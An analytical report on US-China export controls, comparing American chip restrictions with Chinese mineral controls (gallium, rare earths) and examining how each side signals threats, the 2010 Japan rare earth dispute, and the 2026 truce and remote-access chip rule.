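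The gap between prices inside and outside China is better evidence, because growing world demand would lift both. In spring 2026 European buyers paid about five times the Chinese price for gallium, dysprosium and terbium, and almost three times for germanium. The gap is widest for yttrium oxide, which jet engine makers use in heat-resistant coatings. On 17 November 2026 it cost about $1,650 a kilogram in North America and about $9 in China, according to *Can price floors fund rare earth projects beyond China?* (ChinaTechNews, 2026).

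China's mineral controls have affected supplies to varying degrees. The Carnegie Endowment found that the 2023 licensing requirements sharply reduced flows of gallium and germanium, and that buyers responded by stockpiling. The outright ban in December 2024 had modest immediate effects, although antimony prices rose 40%. The rare earth licensing requirements of April 2025 did far more damage. Even after exports recovered, magnets made outside China still sold at a considerable premium, according to the IEA's *Rare earth elements have rapidly moved to the forefront*.

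The carmakers' stoppages of 2025 were tiny compared with the $6.5 trillion of annual output that a complete cut-off would put at risk. The United States and Europe each account for more than $1.5 trillion of that output, and the car industry for over $3 trillion.

### Chips and minerals compared

Market share is a weak guide to how long a chokepoint will last. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) also considers switching costs, the time customers need to approve a new product, inventories, and the time needed to build new capacity.

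Magnets are hard to replace. The IEA expects existing producers outside China, even after their planned expansions, to meet only about a quarter of demand outside China for refined magnet rare earths in 2035, and well below a fifth of demand for magnets. New projects could narrow the gap, but only one supplier outside China makes the equipment for a step important to magnet performance, and it reportedly charges more than ten times the Chinese price. Chips are at least as hard to replace, since China would have to reproduce ASML's lithography machines as well as the factories that use them. But Chinese companies can make up for some of the shortfall by using more of the weaker chips they can get.

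Stockpiling protects buyers of minerals better than buyers of chips, because stored gallium stays as useful as it was while stored chips fall behind newer ones. The IEA estimates that countries outside China could together hold a year's worth of their exposed imports of magnet rare earths at a net cost of about $200 million a year. Camba reports that Hyundai and Kia hold about a year's supply for their electric and hybrid cars, and in February 2026 Trump announced a $12 billion American stockpile plan, according to Industrial Info Resources. Chinese companies stockpiled chips too, but Camba cites an estimate that the performance of leading American AI computers doubles about every nine months. At that rate, a cluster that matched the best American one on the day of a ban would have an eighth of the leader's performance 27 months later.

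Smuggling weakens both sides' controls. Camba cites a median estimate of 140,000 advanced chips smuggled into China in 2024, or 6% to 10% of the country's AI computing capacity, but the number is very uncertain, with a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that chip controls assume officials can check who uses a chip after its sale, detect diversion through other countries and prevent access through the cloud, but the controls themselves don't give officials these abilities. Mineral controls rest on similar assumptions. Gallium would be even harder for Chinese officials to trace than chips, because American buyers need small volumes and traders can melt it down and mix it.

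Beijing has an advantage because it can license its own refiners without involving other governments, whereas Washington needs the cooperation of the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, or has to impose its rules on their companies. Farrell and Newman would expect this, since states that share control of a network's hubs have to coordinate.

The two countries also bear unequal costs from their own controls. Nvidia took a multibillion-dollar charge on unsold stock when Washington required licences for the H20 in 2025 (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026, *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*). China, by contrast, earns little from most of the minerals it restricts. Camba argues that export bans also raise prices for Chinese manufacturers, and cites a 40% jump in China's neodymium-praseodymium price in August 2025. That is weak evidence, because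 neither metal was on the control list. An export ban normally leaves more material at home, and Europe's much higher prices suggest that Chinese manufacturers have gained from the controls.

China's rare earth licences probably did more harm to bystanders than US controls did, because they applied to every country. Washington's blacklist came closest to causing similar damage, through Nexperia. Beijing also uses its leverage in unrelated disputes. *China's Use of Economic Punishment* (Gong, 2026) describes how it restricted dual-use exports to Japan in January 2026, after the Japanese prime minister spoke about a possible Japanese role in a conflict over Taiwan. Such episodes give other governments a reason to help pay for refineries outside China.

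### How leverage shrinks with use

Suppose a mineral ban lasts 12 months and costs the buying country 4 units a month, or 48 in total. The selling country loses 0.5 a month in sales, or 6 over the year, plus another 10 because some customers never return. Its total loss is 16, a third of the buyer's.

Before the next ban, the buyer stockpiles six months' supply. The ban now hurts only in the second half of the year, and the buyer loses 24. If the buyer also finds a new supplier for half of what it uses, it draws on the stockpile half as fast, so the stockpile lasts the whole year.

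| Buyer's preparation | Buyer's loss | Seller's loss | Buyer's loss per unit lost by seller |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48 | 16 | 3 |
| Six-month stockpile | 24 | 16 | 1.5 |
| Six-month stockpile and a new supplier for half its needs | 0 | 16 | 0 |

The table keeps the seller's loss constant for simplicity, although a seller with fewer customers would have less to lose. It also leaves out what the buyer pays for the stockpile and the new supplier. The numbers are invented, but they show that stockpiles and new suppliers strengthen each other. With both, a buyer can neutralise a year-long ban by replacing half or less of the seller's output.

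A threat deters a move if the harm of the punishment, multiplied by how much the move raises the chance of punishment, exceeds the value of the move. Suppose Washington values a new chip control at 30, and a mineral ban is certain if the control goes ahead and will not happen otherwise. The ban would deter Washington if its harm were 48, but not if it were 24.

A threat can shrink the seller's leverage even if the seller never carries it out. Most of China's October 2025 controls never took effect, but companies that read the notices had good reason to order more stock. A government that is losing leverage also has a reason to use it early, before the other side is ready.

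### Which will last longer?

Camba predicts that China's mineral controls will lose their effect but America's chip controls will last. High mineral prices draw investors and governments into developing new supply, as happened after China cut rare earth exports to Japan in 2010. Western engineers developed the main separation methods decades ago, and governments can move fast under pressure, as the American synthetic rubber programme of the 1940s showed. Chip controls regain their force with each new generation of chips, and sales of permitted American chips to China fund the next one.

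This last argument works only if China keeps buying chips, and Beijing was already discouraging purchases by late 2025. Washington also can't collect that revenue from sales it blocks, so denying China computing power reduces the money available for American research.

Global Rift's *Why the West Can't Quit China's Rare Earths* (2026) makes the opposing case that mining is the easy part and that China's hold lies in refining and magnets, where Western money has achieved least. The newsletter overstates the point by claiming that everything planned outside China will meet well under a fifth of the world's magnet demand in 2035. The underlying IEA figure covers only existing producers and their expansions, not new projects, and compares their output only with demand outside China. The IEA still concludes that all existing and announced projects together would be insufficient.

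Japan's experience is evidence both for and against the effectiveness of mineral controls. After the 2010 cut-off, its government and manufacturers reduced the country's rare earth demand by 30%. Fifteen years later, Beijing still considered Japan dependent enough to be worth threatening.

The disagreement is partly about when the outcome of the AI competition will become clear. Camba expects new mineral projects to reduce China's advantage by the early 2030s, if they open at planned capacity. If the next two or three years are decisive for AI, the projects will come too late to help, and China will probably depend on foreign chips for at least that long. Camba's case is stronger over a decade, although it applies better to germanium, which Canada and the United States could produce, than to dysprosium or magnets.

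### Replacement projects in 2026

Governments in advanced economies committed about $65 billion to critical minerals in 2025, more than four times as much as in 2023, according to the IEA. They have spent much less than they promised, and total investment in the sector fell by 9% in 2025. Rare earth refining is the main success so far. The IEA estimates that meeting demand for magnet rare earths outside China would take $60 billion over ten years, nearly half of it for refining.

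Refineries outside China are hard to finance because they cost 20% to over 150% more to build than Chinese ones and about 50% more to run. High prices do not make them safe investments, because Beijing could lift its controls and let prices fall soon after a competitor opened. A truce therefore helps car factories but makes new refineries a riskier investment.

The US Defense Department has dealt with this risk by guaranteeing MP Materials, which runs the Mountain Pass mine in California, at least $110 a kilogram for neodymium-praseodymium for ten years. MP booked $8.1 million in income from the guarantee in the third quarter of 2026. Analysts at the investment firm Sprott think long-term contracts with minimum prices matter more to lenders than today's scarcity prices, ChinaTechNews reports.

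China's progress with chips is harder to measure, because its output of AI chips does not show up in customs records or market prices. In January 2026 Camba wrote that Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and Tencent had postponed major training runs, and that in public data American AI computers had about five times the total training power of Chinese ones. The Institute for Progress forecasts that China will rely heavily on rented and smuggled chips, which also suggests that domestic factories will not meet demand soon.

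Chinese developers have adapted in ways that do not depend on better chips. Jin and colleagues found that after the October 2022 controls, Chinese research moved towards methods that save computing power. They also tracked how often developers copied open AI software projects to modify them. Around major US policy moves, the weekly number of copies per project rose by 0.143 for Chinese-linked projects and 0.012 for American ones. Important model releases may have happened in the same weeks, so the controls may not have caused all of the difference. But DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained its V3 and R1 models on H800s, chips that Nvidia had weakened to comply with US rules. Open models such as Moonshot's Kimi K3 show that Chinese developers remain competitive despite a shortage of computing power.

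### Preventing, reversing and delaying

China's mineral restrictions have a poor record of preventing new chip controls, since Washington kept adding controls after China began to retaliate. Fear of China's response may have delayed some of them, including the affiliates rule, which officials drafted about three months before issuing it.

Minerals have been more effective at reversing controls, though only recent ones. The controls that Washington gave up in the June and October 2025 deals were all less than a year old, and the main restrictions from 2022 and 2023 remained. In a partial exception in late 2025, Washington let selected Chinese customers buy Nvidia's H200, a more powerful chip than the H20. Minerals may have contributed to that decision, but Washington also charged a fee on the sales, which suggests a commercial motive.

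Time may be the most valuable thing Beijing has gained. The truce has let subsidiaries of blacklisted Chinese companies keep buying American goods for more than a year, while domestic chipmakers work on replacements. It has also given foreign manufacturers time to stockpile minerals and finance refineries, and Beijing has tried to hinder those efforts. On 22 June 2026, two weeks after Washington expanded its list of Chinese military companies, China put ten American organisations on its export control list, including MP Materials and the magnet maker USA Rare Earth. Shanghai Metals Market's *China Hits Back* judged the move largely symbolic for magnet exports, but expected higher costs and delays for the American companies trying to replace Chinese suppliers.

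## How clearly do the two governments signal?

Foreign officials have mostly had to infer from timing which action each Chinese mineral control was responding to, so they may not understand the signal. American officials publish long explanations of their policies, but they have revised or traded away several of them, so China may not believe what they signal.

### What makes a threat credible

Anyone can announce a threat, so a rival learns little from the announcement alone. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, described two ways leaders can make a threat more convincing. They can sink costs by paying for something in advance, such as mobilising troops. They can also tie their hands by arranging to suffer later if they back down, usually because an audience at home would punish them.

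Suppose a rival's surrender is worth 20 to a determined government and 5 to a half-hearted one. If making a threat means losing 8 whatever the rival does, the half-hearted government will not make it, because it would lose 3 even if the rival gave in at once. Now suppose the government loses 8 only if it makes a threat and then backs down. A half-hearted government that bluffs gains 5 if the rival yields and loses 8 if it doesn't, so bluffing is worthwhile whenever the rival yields more than about 62% of the time. A modest penalty for backing down therefore fails to stop bluffs against a timid opponent. In Fearon's model, leaders choose the size of this penalty, and those who make threats choose one large enough that nobody bluffs.

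Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* adds instalment costs, which a state continues to incur over time, and reducible costs, which it incurs now but partly recovers if it carries out the threat. In Quek's experiments, all four kinds of cost made signals more credible when high, but only reducible costs did so when low. China's spending on its own chip industry looks like a reducible cost, since the factories would be worth most if trade with the United States broke down.

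By these standards, the gallium ban of December 2024 was a weak signal of resolve. Chinese firms sold so little gallium to American buyers that even a half-hearted government could have imposed the ban. It showed what Beijing could do much more clearly than how far it would go. American chip controls have cost American companies billions of dollars in sales, which is good evidence that Washington cares about denying China computing power.

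Trump's threat of a 100% tariff in October 2025 came with a date, a common way to make backing down harder. Two days later he wrote that things would "all be fine". Investors had reacted badly to the threat, not the retreat, so he lost little by backing down. The expiry dates in the truce don't bind Beijing tightly either, because the commerce ministry can move them by issuing a short notice.

### What makes a threat understood

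A believable threat still fails if the target does not know what it is about. In game theory, a fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Suppose American officials correctly guess that a Chinese graphite control is retaliation for a US chip rule. If Chinese officials can't tell that Washington has understood, they may repeat the message more forcefully, and Washington may mistake the repetition for a new attack.

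The political scientist James Morrow devotes a chapter of *Cross-domain deterrence* to international law and the common knowledge that cross-domain threats require. Treaties can supply that knowledge because they state publicly which acts permit which responses. The WTO's rules on retaliation did this for trade until governments stopped using them for their largest disputes. Lawyers see a similar gap in computer warfare, and the Lieber Institute's *Implementing Integrated Deterrence in the Cyber Domain* warns of accidental escalation where rivals lack shared experience and "established norms of behavior".

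Gurantz (2024), in *Symbolic Communication and Cross-Domain Deterrence*, argues that retaliation in kind is essentially symbolic, because its resemblance to the original act shows which act prompted it. He writes that threats to retaliate in another domain often lack credibility, though they can sometimes acquire a symbolic link to the act.

China's ministries have acknowledged retaliating with tariffs and port fees but have avoided describing their mineral controls as retaliation. The October 2025 controls, however, included an ownership test and a chip threshold copied from American rules, which pointed to the United States as the target more clearly than anything ministry spokespeople said.

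### How Beijing has warned of military force

China's warnings about war are much easier to read than its warnings about trade. *China's Forbearance Has Limits* (Godwin and Miller, 2013), a study for the US National Defense University, compared official Chinese statements with what China's forces then did in crises from 1961 to 2004. It found that as a crisis worsens, Beijing uses both higher-ranking speakers and sharper language.

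Chinese official statements are ranked by authority on three parallel scales. Among leaders, the scale runs from a provincial governor up to the party's general secretary. Official protests rise from a remark at a foreign ministry briefing to a spokesman's statement, then a statement in the ministry's own name, and finally a statement by the government. In the party newspaper, *People's Daily*, only a few labelled types of article carry the leadership's authority, and the editorial ranks highest among those in regular use. Most commentary from the Xinhua news agency does not carry that authority.

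China's warning phrases also differ in severity. "Playing with fire" is a mild warning, "China's forbearance has limits" is more serious, and "Do not complain later that we did not give you clear warning in advance" is among the most serious.

The border crisis with Vietnam illustrates this system. In July 1978 regional officials protested about incidents on the border. By November the foreign ministry was warning Hanoi not to mistake restraint for weakness, and a *People's Daily* editorial asked "How far will you go?" On 25 December another editorial said that Vietnam had "gone far enough" and should not complain later that it had not been warned. Chinese troops attacked 54 days later, on 17 February 1979.

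The two editorials complained about the border, but Beijing was reacting to other events. The November editorial came just after Vietnam signed a security treaty with the Soviet Union, and the December one coincided with Vietnam's full-scale assault on Cambodia. Even here, readers in Hanoi had to make the connection themselves.

Beijing's clear warnings did not reliably deter its opponents. Godwin and Miller count four occasions on which Beijing openly deployed major forces as a deterrent, and it went to war in three of them. Strong warnings were not always followed by force, either. In 1999 Beijing issued warnings over Taiwan at the highest levels of authority but did not attack. This does not show that it was bluffing, because the warnings may have worked and made an attack unnecessary. For the same reason, counting which phrases came before military action will underrate those that deterred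 successfully.

### Do trade warnings follow the same pattern?

The commerce ministry's statements show no comparable ladder. The table sets some of its main remarks on export controls beside what came next.

| Date | What the ministry said | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 6 July 2023 | Washington was "abusing export control measures" | No new mineral control until 20 October, after another American chip rule |
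| 3 December 2024 | Washington had "abused export control measures" | The ban on gallium, germanium and antimony came the same day |
| 16 January 2025 | China would add strategic resources to its control list "in due course" | Licences for five metals, 19 days later |
| 12 October 2025 | Washington had imposed a string of restrictions since the Madrid talks | China had announced its controls three days earlier and suspended them in November |
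| 17 November 2026 | China would "take countermeasures" if Washington insisted on "going its own way" | A week later the ministry extended the suspension of the mineral ban |

The complaint about abuse of export controls has appeared on the day of a ban, months before a control and, in November 2026, a week before a concession, so it is closer to a routine expression of displeasure than to a warning. Only the January 2025 remark named a particular kind of future step, and that step was later taken.

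An invented example shows why common phrases carry little information. Suppose Beijing retaliates against one American measure in five, and the ministry complains of abuse in 90% of the cases where it goes on to retaliate and 80% of the cases where it doesn't. An observer who hears the complaint should raise their estimate of the chance of retaliation from 20% to only 22%. If some other phrase appeared in 60% of the first group and 5% of the second, hearing it should raise the estimate to 75%. Beijing has such phrases for war, but five statements are far too few to show whether one is emerging for trade.

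China's statements of 17 November 2026 about a new American rule on remote access to advanced chips also show how easily a warning can change when it is reported. Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) quotes a conditional threat from the commerce ministry, but the newspaper's headline said that China "vows firm countermeasures" and left out the condition. On the same day, a foreign ministry spokesperson promised "necessary steps" without any condition, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). "Countermeasures" is the stronger word, but the foreign ministry's promise is the firmer commitment because it is unconditional. Godwin and Miller's ladders don't help an analyst decide which statement to believe, because they rank the foreign ministry's protests but have no separate place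 for a commerce ministry spokesperson.

Before using force, Beijing explained at length why its adversary deserved punishment, partly to win sympathy abroad. When restricting mineral exports, it has usually denied that it was punishing anyone, most likely for legal reasons. Governments can defend export controls as national security measures, and an official who described them as retaliation would weaken that defence.

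### Did China embargo rare earths to Japan in 2010?

The best-known case of unannounced retaliation is still disputed sixteen years later. On 7 September 2010 a Chinese fishing boat collided with two Japanese coast guard vessels near islands that Japan administers as the Senkaku and China claims as the Diaoyu. Japan arrested the captain and on 19 September extended his detention. From 21 September Japanese companies reported that rare earths had stopped leaving Chinese ports. Japan released the captain a few days later, and some shipments resumed before the end of the month, but delays lasted into November. Beijing announced neither a halt nor a resumption. The Carnegie Council's *Rare Earths Diplomacy* (2010) says the embargo "ended as it began, quietly and without official notification".

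The case that China deliberately embargoed rare earth exports to Japan rests mainly on what traders reported at the time. Japan's economy ministry surveyed 152 firms, and 66 replied. All 31 that traded in rare earths reported trouble, according to Vekasi (2018) in *Politics, markets, and rare commodities*. A quarter had met new procedures at the licensing stage, 35% said customs had refused their exports and 45% said officials had stopped goods in the customs area. In *Critical Mineral Export Restrictions*, Wang, Cook and Teixeira write that a manufacturing executive in China described an instruction from customs to "stop exports until the 29th". They also write that an article in *People's Daily* in late 2012 more or less admitted the halt, though by Godwin and Miller's rule the article's authority depends on what kind of article it was.

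The sceptics point out that China had other reasons to export less. In July 2010, two months before the collision, it had cut its export quota for the rest of the year by 72%. Chinese leaders denied any embargo, and Vekasi notes that Japanese officials and companies had a motive to exaggerate. Johnston (2013), in *How New and Assertive Is China's New Assertiveness?*, studied imports of particular rare earths at four Japanese ports and concluded that the claim of an embargo needed much more evidence. King and Armstrong raised similar doubts in *Did China really ban rare earth metals exports to Japan?* (2013).

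Simon Evenett and Johannes Fritz examined United Nations data in a 2023 report for Global Trade Alert, a service that monitors trade policy. They found that the value of Japan's rare earth imports from China did fall sharply in October and November 2010. But it fell as sharply at least three more times by 2013, and nobody alleged an embargo on those occasions.

They also tested whether China had singled out any country. For each month from 2010 to 2019, they divided a country's share of all Western imports of Chinese rare earths by that country's median share. A result well below 1 would mean that the country was getting unusually little while others were not. Large drops were rare for Japan, but Australia's share was at least 75% below its median in 24 of the 120 months, perhaps because Australia buys so little that one missed shipment noticeably lowers its share.

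The test is sensible for long embargoes but works poorly for this episode. Japan normally takes about half of the total, so a cut to Japan also reduces the total. Suppose China usually ships 50 tonnes to Japan and 50 to everyone else, and then blocks Japan for the last ten days of September. Japan receives about 33 tonnes out of 83, or 40%. The ratio of that share to its usual 50% is 0.8, which looks like an ordinary month. China would have to withhold 86% of Japan's supply for the entire month for the ratio to fall to 0.25. If Chinese officials also delayed American and European cargoes, as newspapers reported that October, Japan's share might hardly move.

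The data also record value rather than tonnage, so a jump in price can hide a fall in the amount shipped. They combine costly heavy rare earths with cheap light ones, and one of the four customs codes covers the alloy in cigarette-lighter flints. Evenett and Fritz acknowledge some of these limits and allow that disruptions did occur. Their evidence is strong against the idea that China routinely cut off Western buyers during the 2010s, but much weaker on what happened during the ten days in September 2010.

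Quotas are a weak explanation for the halt in shipments during those days. Industry observers did not expect exporters to use up their quotas before late October, according to Wang and colleagues, and traders said that even firms with quota to spare had "been dissuaded" from shipping. Someone with authority over customs almost certainly stopped the cargoes because of the captain. It is less clear who gave the order. China's commerce minister suggested on television that companies were pausing shipments out of patriotism. A commentary published by the Canon Institute for Global Studies in Tokyo during another crisis over the islands raised the possibility of a group of like-minded customs officials acting on their own initiative over rare earths (CIGS, 2012). The later delays are even harder to interpret because the lower quota may have been running out by then.

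The delays continued after Japan released the captain. The p0 term in the deterrence condition measures this kind of failed assurance. Secrecy made the failure worse because Beijing could not publicly lift an embargo it had never admitted.

Japan acted on its belief that China had imposed an embargo. Its government spent about $513 million on subsidies to reduce the country's need for Chinese rare earths, and Japan's reliance on China fell from over 90% of imports by weight to around 60% in early 2018. Vekasi found in a statistical analysis that the quotas and prices did not fully explain the change. American buyers faced much the same market without the political pressure, and they diversified less. Beijing therefore suffered many of the consequences of an openly declared embargo and gained only the captain's release.

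### The same dispute with better data

China and Japan fell out over Taiwan in November 2025. In December, China stopped exporting dysprosium, terbium and gallium to Japan and nearly stopped exporting yttrium oxide, according to Reuters' *China squeezes Japan over rare earths in repeat of 2010 showdown* (2026). The Chinese commerce ministry did not announce a ban on dual-use exports to Japan until 6 January 2026. *China Reportedly Blocks Rare Earth Exports to Japan, Targeting Defense Supply Chains* (2026), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, cites reports that China was also withholding rare earths from some Japanese firms.

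This time outsiders could check, because Chinese customs data list the elements separately. China exported no dysprosium or terbium products to Japan in the first half of 2026, according to Caixin's *Japan Faces Heavy Rare-Earth Shortage as China Curbs Supply* (2026), down from about 14 tonnes a month in 2024, according to Reuters. Finished magnets kept arriving in normal quantities at least until May, when Silverado's *China's Global Exports of Rare Earths* (2026) recorded a decline.

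The figures show whether shipments to Japan stopped, which nobody could prove in 2010, but not what Tokyo would have to do to restart them. If Tokyo withdrew a remark about Taiwan, it would be guessing at China's terms, as American officials were in December 2024.

### Mixed signals from Washington

Several departments share American policy on China. The Commerce Department writes export controls, the Trade Representative runs tariff investigations, the Treasury has led the talks with Beijing, and the Pentagon lists Chinese military companies. Lindsay and Gartzke argue that deterrence is harder partly because new tools are spread across bureaucratic jurisdictions.

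Each department also follows its own timetable. The United States decided in April 2025 to impose port fees, but they took effect in October, during the dispute over minerals, and looked like a new escalation.

The affiliates rule may be the clearest case of misreading. Beijing reportedly blamed it on hawks in the administration, although the Commerce Department had consulted the Treasury first. If Beijing was wrong, it tried to get Trump's attention because it overestimated the split within his administration. Each government knows how muddled its own process is but sees only the other's finished measures, so it may mistake the results of a backlog for a coordinated plan, or think a planned measure came from officials defying their leadership.

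US policy on chip sales to China has changed direction more than once. Washington restricted Nvidia's H20 in April 2025, reversed itself in July and later approved the stronger H200 for a fee. In November 2026 it tightened the rules again and began requiring licences for shipments of advanced chips to companies in Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil. A Chinese official could reasonably conclude that the policy is driven by security, by money or by personal lobbying of the president.

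Congress also sends signals. In October 2025 the Senate passed a defence bill with a clause that would have made chipmakers serve American customers before Chinese ones. The final law left the clause out that December, and Trump approved H200 sales to China the same month. Had the clause survived, it would have been a good example of tied hands, because a president cannot easily bargain away a limit that Congress has written into law.

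Courts can take away a government's threat. In February 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled that the emergency-powers law behind Trump's broadest tariffs did not authorise them. Those tariffs had prompted China's rare earth licences of April 2025, but Reuters' *China's Tight Control Over Rare Earths Remains Painful Legacy of Invalidated Tariffs* describes how the licences stayed in place. If Beijing had called the licences a countermeasure, Washington could have asked it to withdraw them once the tariffs were struck down. But the ministry had presented them as ordinary regulation, with no stated link to the tariffs.

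The United States damages its credibility most when it calls a control non-negotiable and then negotiates over it. Biden officials called their chip rules non-negotiable. Trump's officials defended the H20 restriction and the affiliates rule as security measures, then gave up both for rare earths. In Fearon's terms, a leader who calls a policy non-negotiable is trying to tie his own hands, and each time he abandons such a policy without penalty, the next declaration is less credible.

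Washington's actions still suggest a consistent policy, since it has traded away controls less than a year old and kept its near-ban on the most powerful chips. But no American official has stated that policy publicly, so Beijing has reason to test it whenever a new control appears.

### Mixed signals from Beijing

Chinese measures change direction less often than American ones, and the motives behind them are harder to see. China's legal cases against American companies usually have some basis, as the Nvidia case did, so an investigation may be retaliation, ordinary law enforcement or both. An American negotiator who wants an investigation closed has to ask Beijing to interfere with a regulator that Beijing describes as independent of the trade dispute. Micron's executives had the same difficulty in 2023.

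Licensing produces the most confusion, because nobody outside the ministry sees why an application succeeds or fails. *Divide and Rule?* (Evenett, 2026) found that in the six months after the Busan truce, China shipped more rare earth magnets to the world than in any of the previous four years, but distributed them unevenly. A country may have received less because it was out of favour or because its factories ordered less. Silverado describes two product groups whose shipments to the United States were strong in March 2026 and back to zero by May. American officials could have read the March shipments as a concession or the May drop as a threat, but the buyers may have placed one large order in March and needed nothing more.

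Broad controls also make it unclear which country is the target. Beijing introduced the April 2025 licences just after an American tariff, but Reuters found that it had cut off Japan and Germany from some rare earths more drastically than the United States. Germany had played no part in the American tariffs, so officials in Berlin could learn from the shortage only that their country was vulnerable.

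### Does ambiguity help?

Governments sometimes prefer to be unclear. An unannounced penalty lets the target give way without publicly surrendering, and lets the punisher stop without admitting it has backed down. A government that makes a public demand and is refused has to choose between escalating and looking weak. According to the 2012 CIGS commentary, openly using rare earths against Japan would have taken that year's crisis "to a new level". In October 2025 China could suspend its new controls easily, partly because it had never publicly tied them to a demand that Washington then refused.

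Denying coercion does not reliably save face for either side. Japanese critics attacked their government for giving in to China in 2010 even though China denied applying any pressure. The denials did not protect China's reputation as a supplier either, because buyers acted on their suspicions. Uncertainty about motives can also cause harm when the original action was not retaliation. This may have happened in May 2025, when Washington retaliated over rare earth delays that were perhaps only administrative.

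A government can keep its motive for a penalty vague in public to save face, and privately state exactly what would bring the penalty and what would end it, so that the other side doesn't have to guess. Beijing seems to have tried something like this in 2023, when it told American and European officials about the gallium licences in advance and, by one account, its diplomats privately admitted that the Micron decision was retaliation. In Fearon's terms, private threats are weaker signals because a leader faces no backlash at home for abandoning a threat that nobody there heard.

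They also need a channel that both sides trust. In October 2025 Bessent and He Lifeng had one, and within about two weeks of Trump's tariff threat they had worked out which suspensions to exchange. Washington and Beijing had no such working channel just after the gallium ban, when the Biden administration had seven weeks left and could offer little that its successor would have to honour.

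## What has kept the truce in place through 2026?

Bessent and He Lifeng kept talking after October 2025, and the truce they worked out has now lasted thirteen months. Both governments continued to restrict each other's trade in that time, but most of their new measures fell outside the set of tariffs, port fees and export controls that the truce had suspended. China's blacklisting of ten American organisations in June 2026, for example, did not affect any of the suspended measures.

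### From the January chip rule to the September summit

Washington loosened its export controls on 15 January, when a rule in the Federal Register (2026) ended the presumption that it would refuse licences to sell China H200-class chips and introduced case-by-case review. A chip qualified if its total processing performance (TPP), roughly its peak speed multiplied by the length of the numbers it handles, was below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth was below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Sellers had to certify that American customers would not wait longer for their own orders. They could ship China at most half as many of a given chip as they had shipped to American users, and an independent American laboratory had to test samples before export.

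Chinese orders for the H200 were weak, partly by Beijing's choice. Chinese customs officers had been stopping Nvidia shipments since late 2025, and Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, a research note of 2 December 2026, describes Beijing as trying to forgo American chips to push its own industry towards self-reliance. Washington therefore gained little leverage from the H200, because threatening to withdraw a licence works only if the buyer wants the chips.

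The January rule kept the presumption of refusal for data centres that Chinese companies owned outside China, and in May Washington again tightened its controls on Chinese companies' overseas units. Chinese companies could still legally rent computing power from data centres they did not own.

Both governments also moved to restrict exports of AI itself. According to an October article in the legal publication Lawfare, the Commerce Department used export controls on 12 June to make the American developer Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. On 16 October China's commerce ministry proposed controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne reported that the draft covered the deployment of restricted models overseas but not their use through a website, app or programming interface. Washington, by contrast, acted against remote use of American chips a month later.

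Meanwhile, the leaders exchanged ordinary commercial concessions. Trump visited Beijing in May and obtained a pledge to buy Boeing aircraft. AP's *Trump welcomes China's Xi to Washington with planeside ceremony* (2026) reported that Xi arrived in Washington on 23 September, after officials had agreed to extend the truce. The Straits Times' *China says US trade truce extension creates space to advance talks* (2026) lists the other results: talks on matching tariff cuts for $30 billion of goods, a working group on agriculture and a deal on coal imports for 2027 and 2028.

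The first truce ran for a year, but the September extension added only two months, moving the main deadline from 10 November 2026 to 10 January 2027. China's commerce ministry said the time would let both sides evaluate how they were carrying out their arrangements, according to CNA's *China says US trade truce extension creates space to advance talks* (2026). Trump and Xi met again in November at the APEC summit in Shenzhen but left the tariff deal unfinished.

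### The remote access rule

Washington had been considering limits on rented chips for months. *US weighs limits on China's access to chips in overseas data centers* (Wang, 2026) reported on them at the end of August, before the Washington summit. The politics then shifted when Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November. Megaspeed, a Singapore company, was under investigation for supplying American computing power to Chinese customers. Rhodium Group relays reports that the Commerce Department had paused that investigation after Nvidia's general counsel contacted it.

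On 16 November the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued its rule, which took effect three days later. The bureau had decided in 2009 and again in 2014 that selling computing capacity over a network was not an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. So the new rule controls the chips and what their owner does with them. A company needs a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips if it knows that they will go into a data centre anywhere in the world that provides more than 12 million TPP to customers with headquarters or a parent company in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.

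An H100, Nvidia's leading chip of 2023, has a TPP of about 15,800, so the threshold equals some 760 of them, which is tiny by AI standards. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the bureau adds together data centres that share work over a network, so operators can't easily split a large contract into small ones. Chinese companies that wanted to rent a million H100s without licences would need more than 1,300 separate, unconnected sites.

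The rule also covers chips already installed, because a data centre that starts serving Chinese customers above the threshold has changed the chips' use. Operators that were doing so before 19 November have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". The bureau exempted the recommendation systems that online shops and social media companies run.

A second part of the rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, because the bureau sees a higher-than-normal risk that buyers there will pass them on. Buyers with American headquarters are exempt if the exporters file reports. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) adds that the Commerce Department will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions. That is a cross-domain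 threat against third countries, whose exports to the United States could be restricted if they fail to police American chips.

### How much computing power is at stake

*ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* (Garcia Herrero, 2026) cites Institute for Progress estimates that chips rented abroad supply 23% of China's computing power in 2026 and could supply 32% by 2027. Southeast Asia accounts for two thirds of the rented computing power, or about 15% of China's total. *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (ServerNews, 2026), a Russian trade report that relays the South China Morning Post, puts the rented computing power at the equivalent of one million H100s in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027.

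The rented share of China's compute is uncertain because nobody knows the total. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates the total at the equivalent of 2.8 million H100s, including rented and smuggled chips, with a 90% range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million. One million rented chips would be 36% of the central estimate but 21% of the highest.

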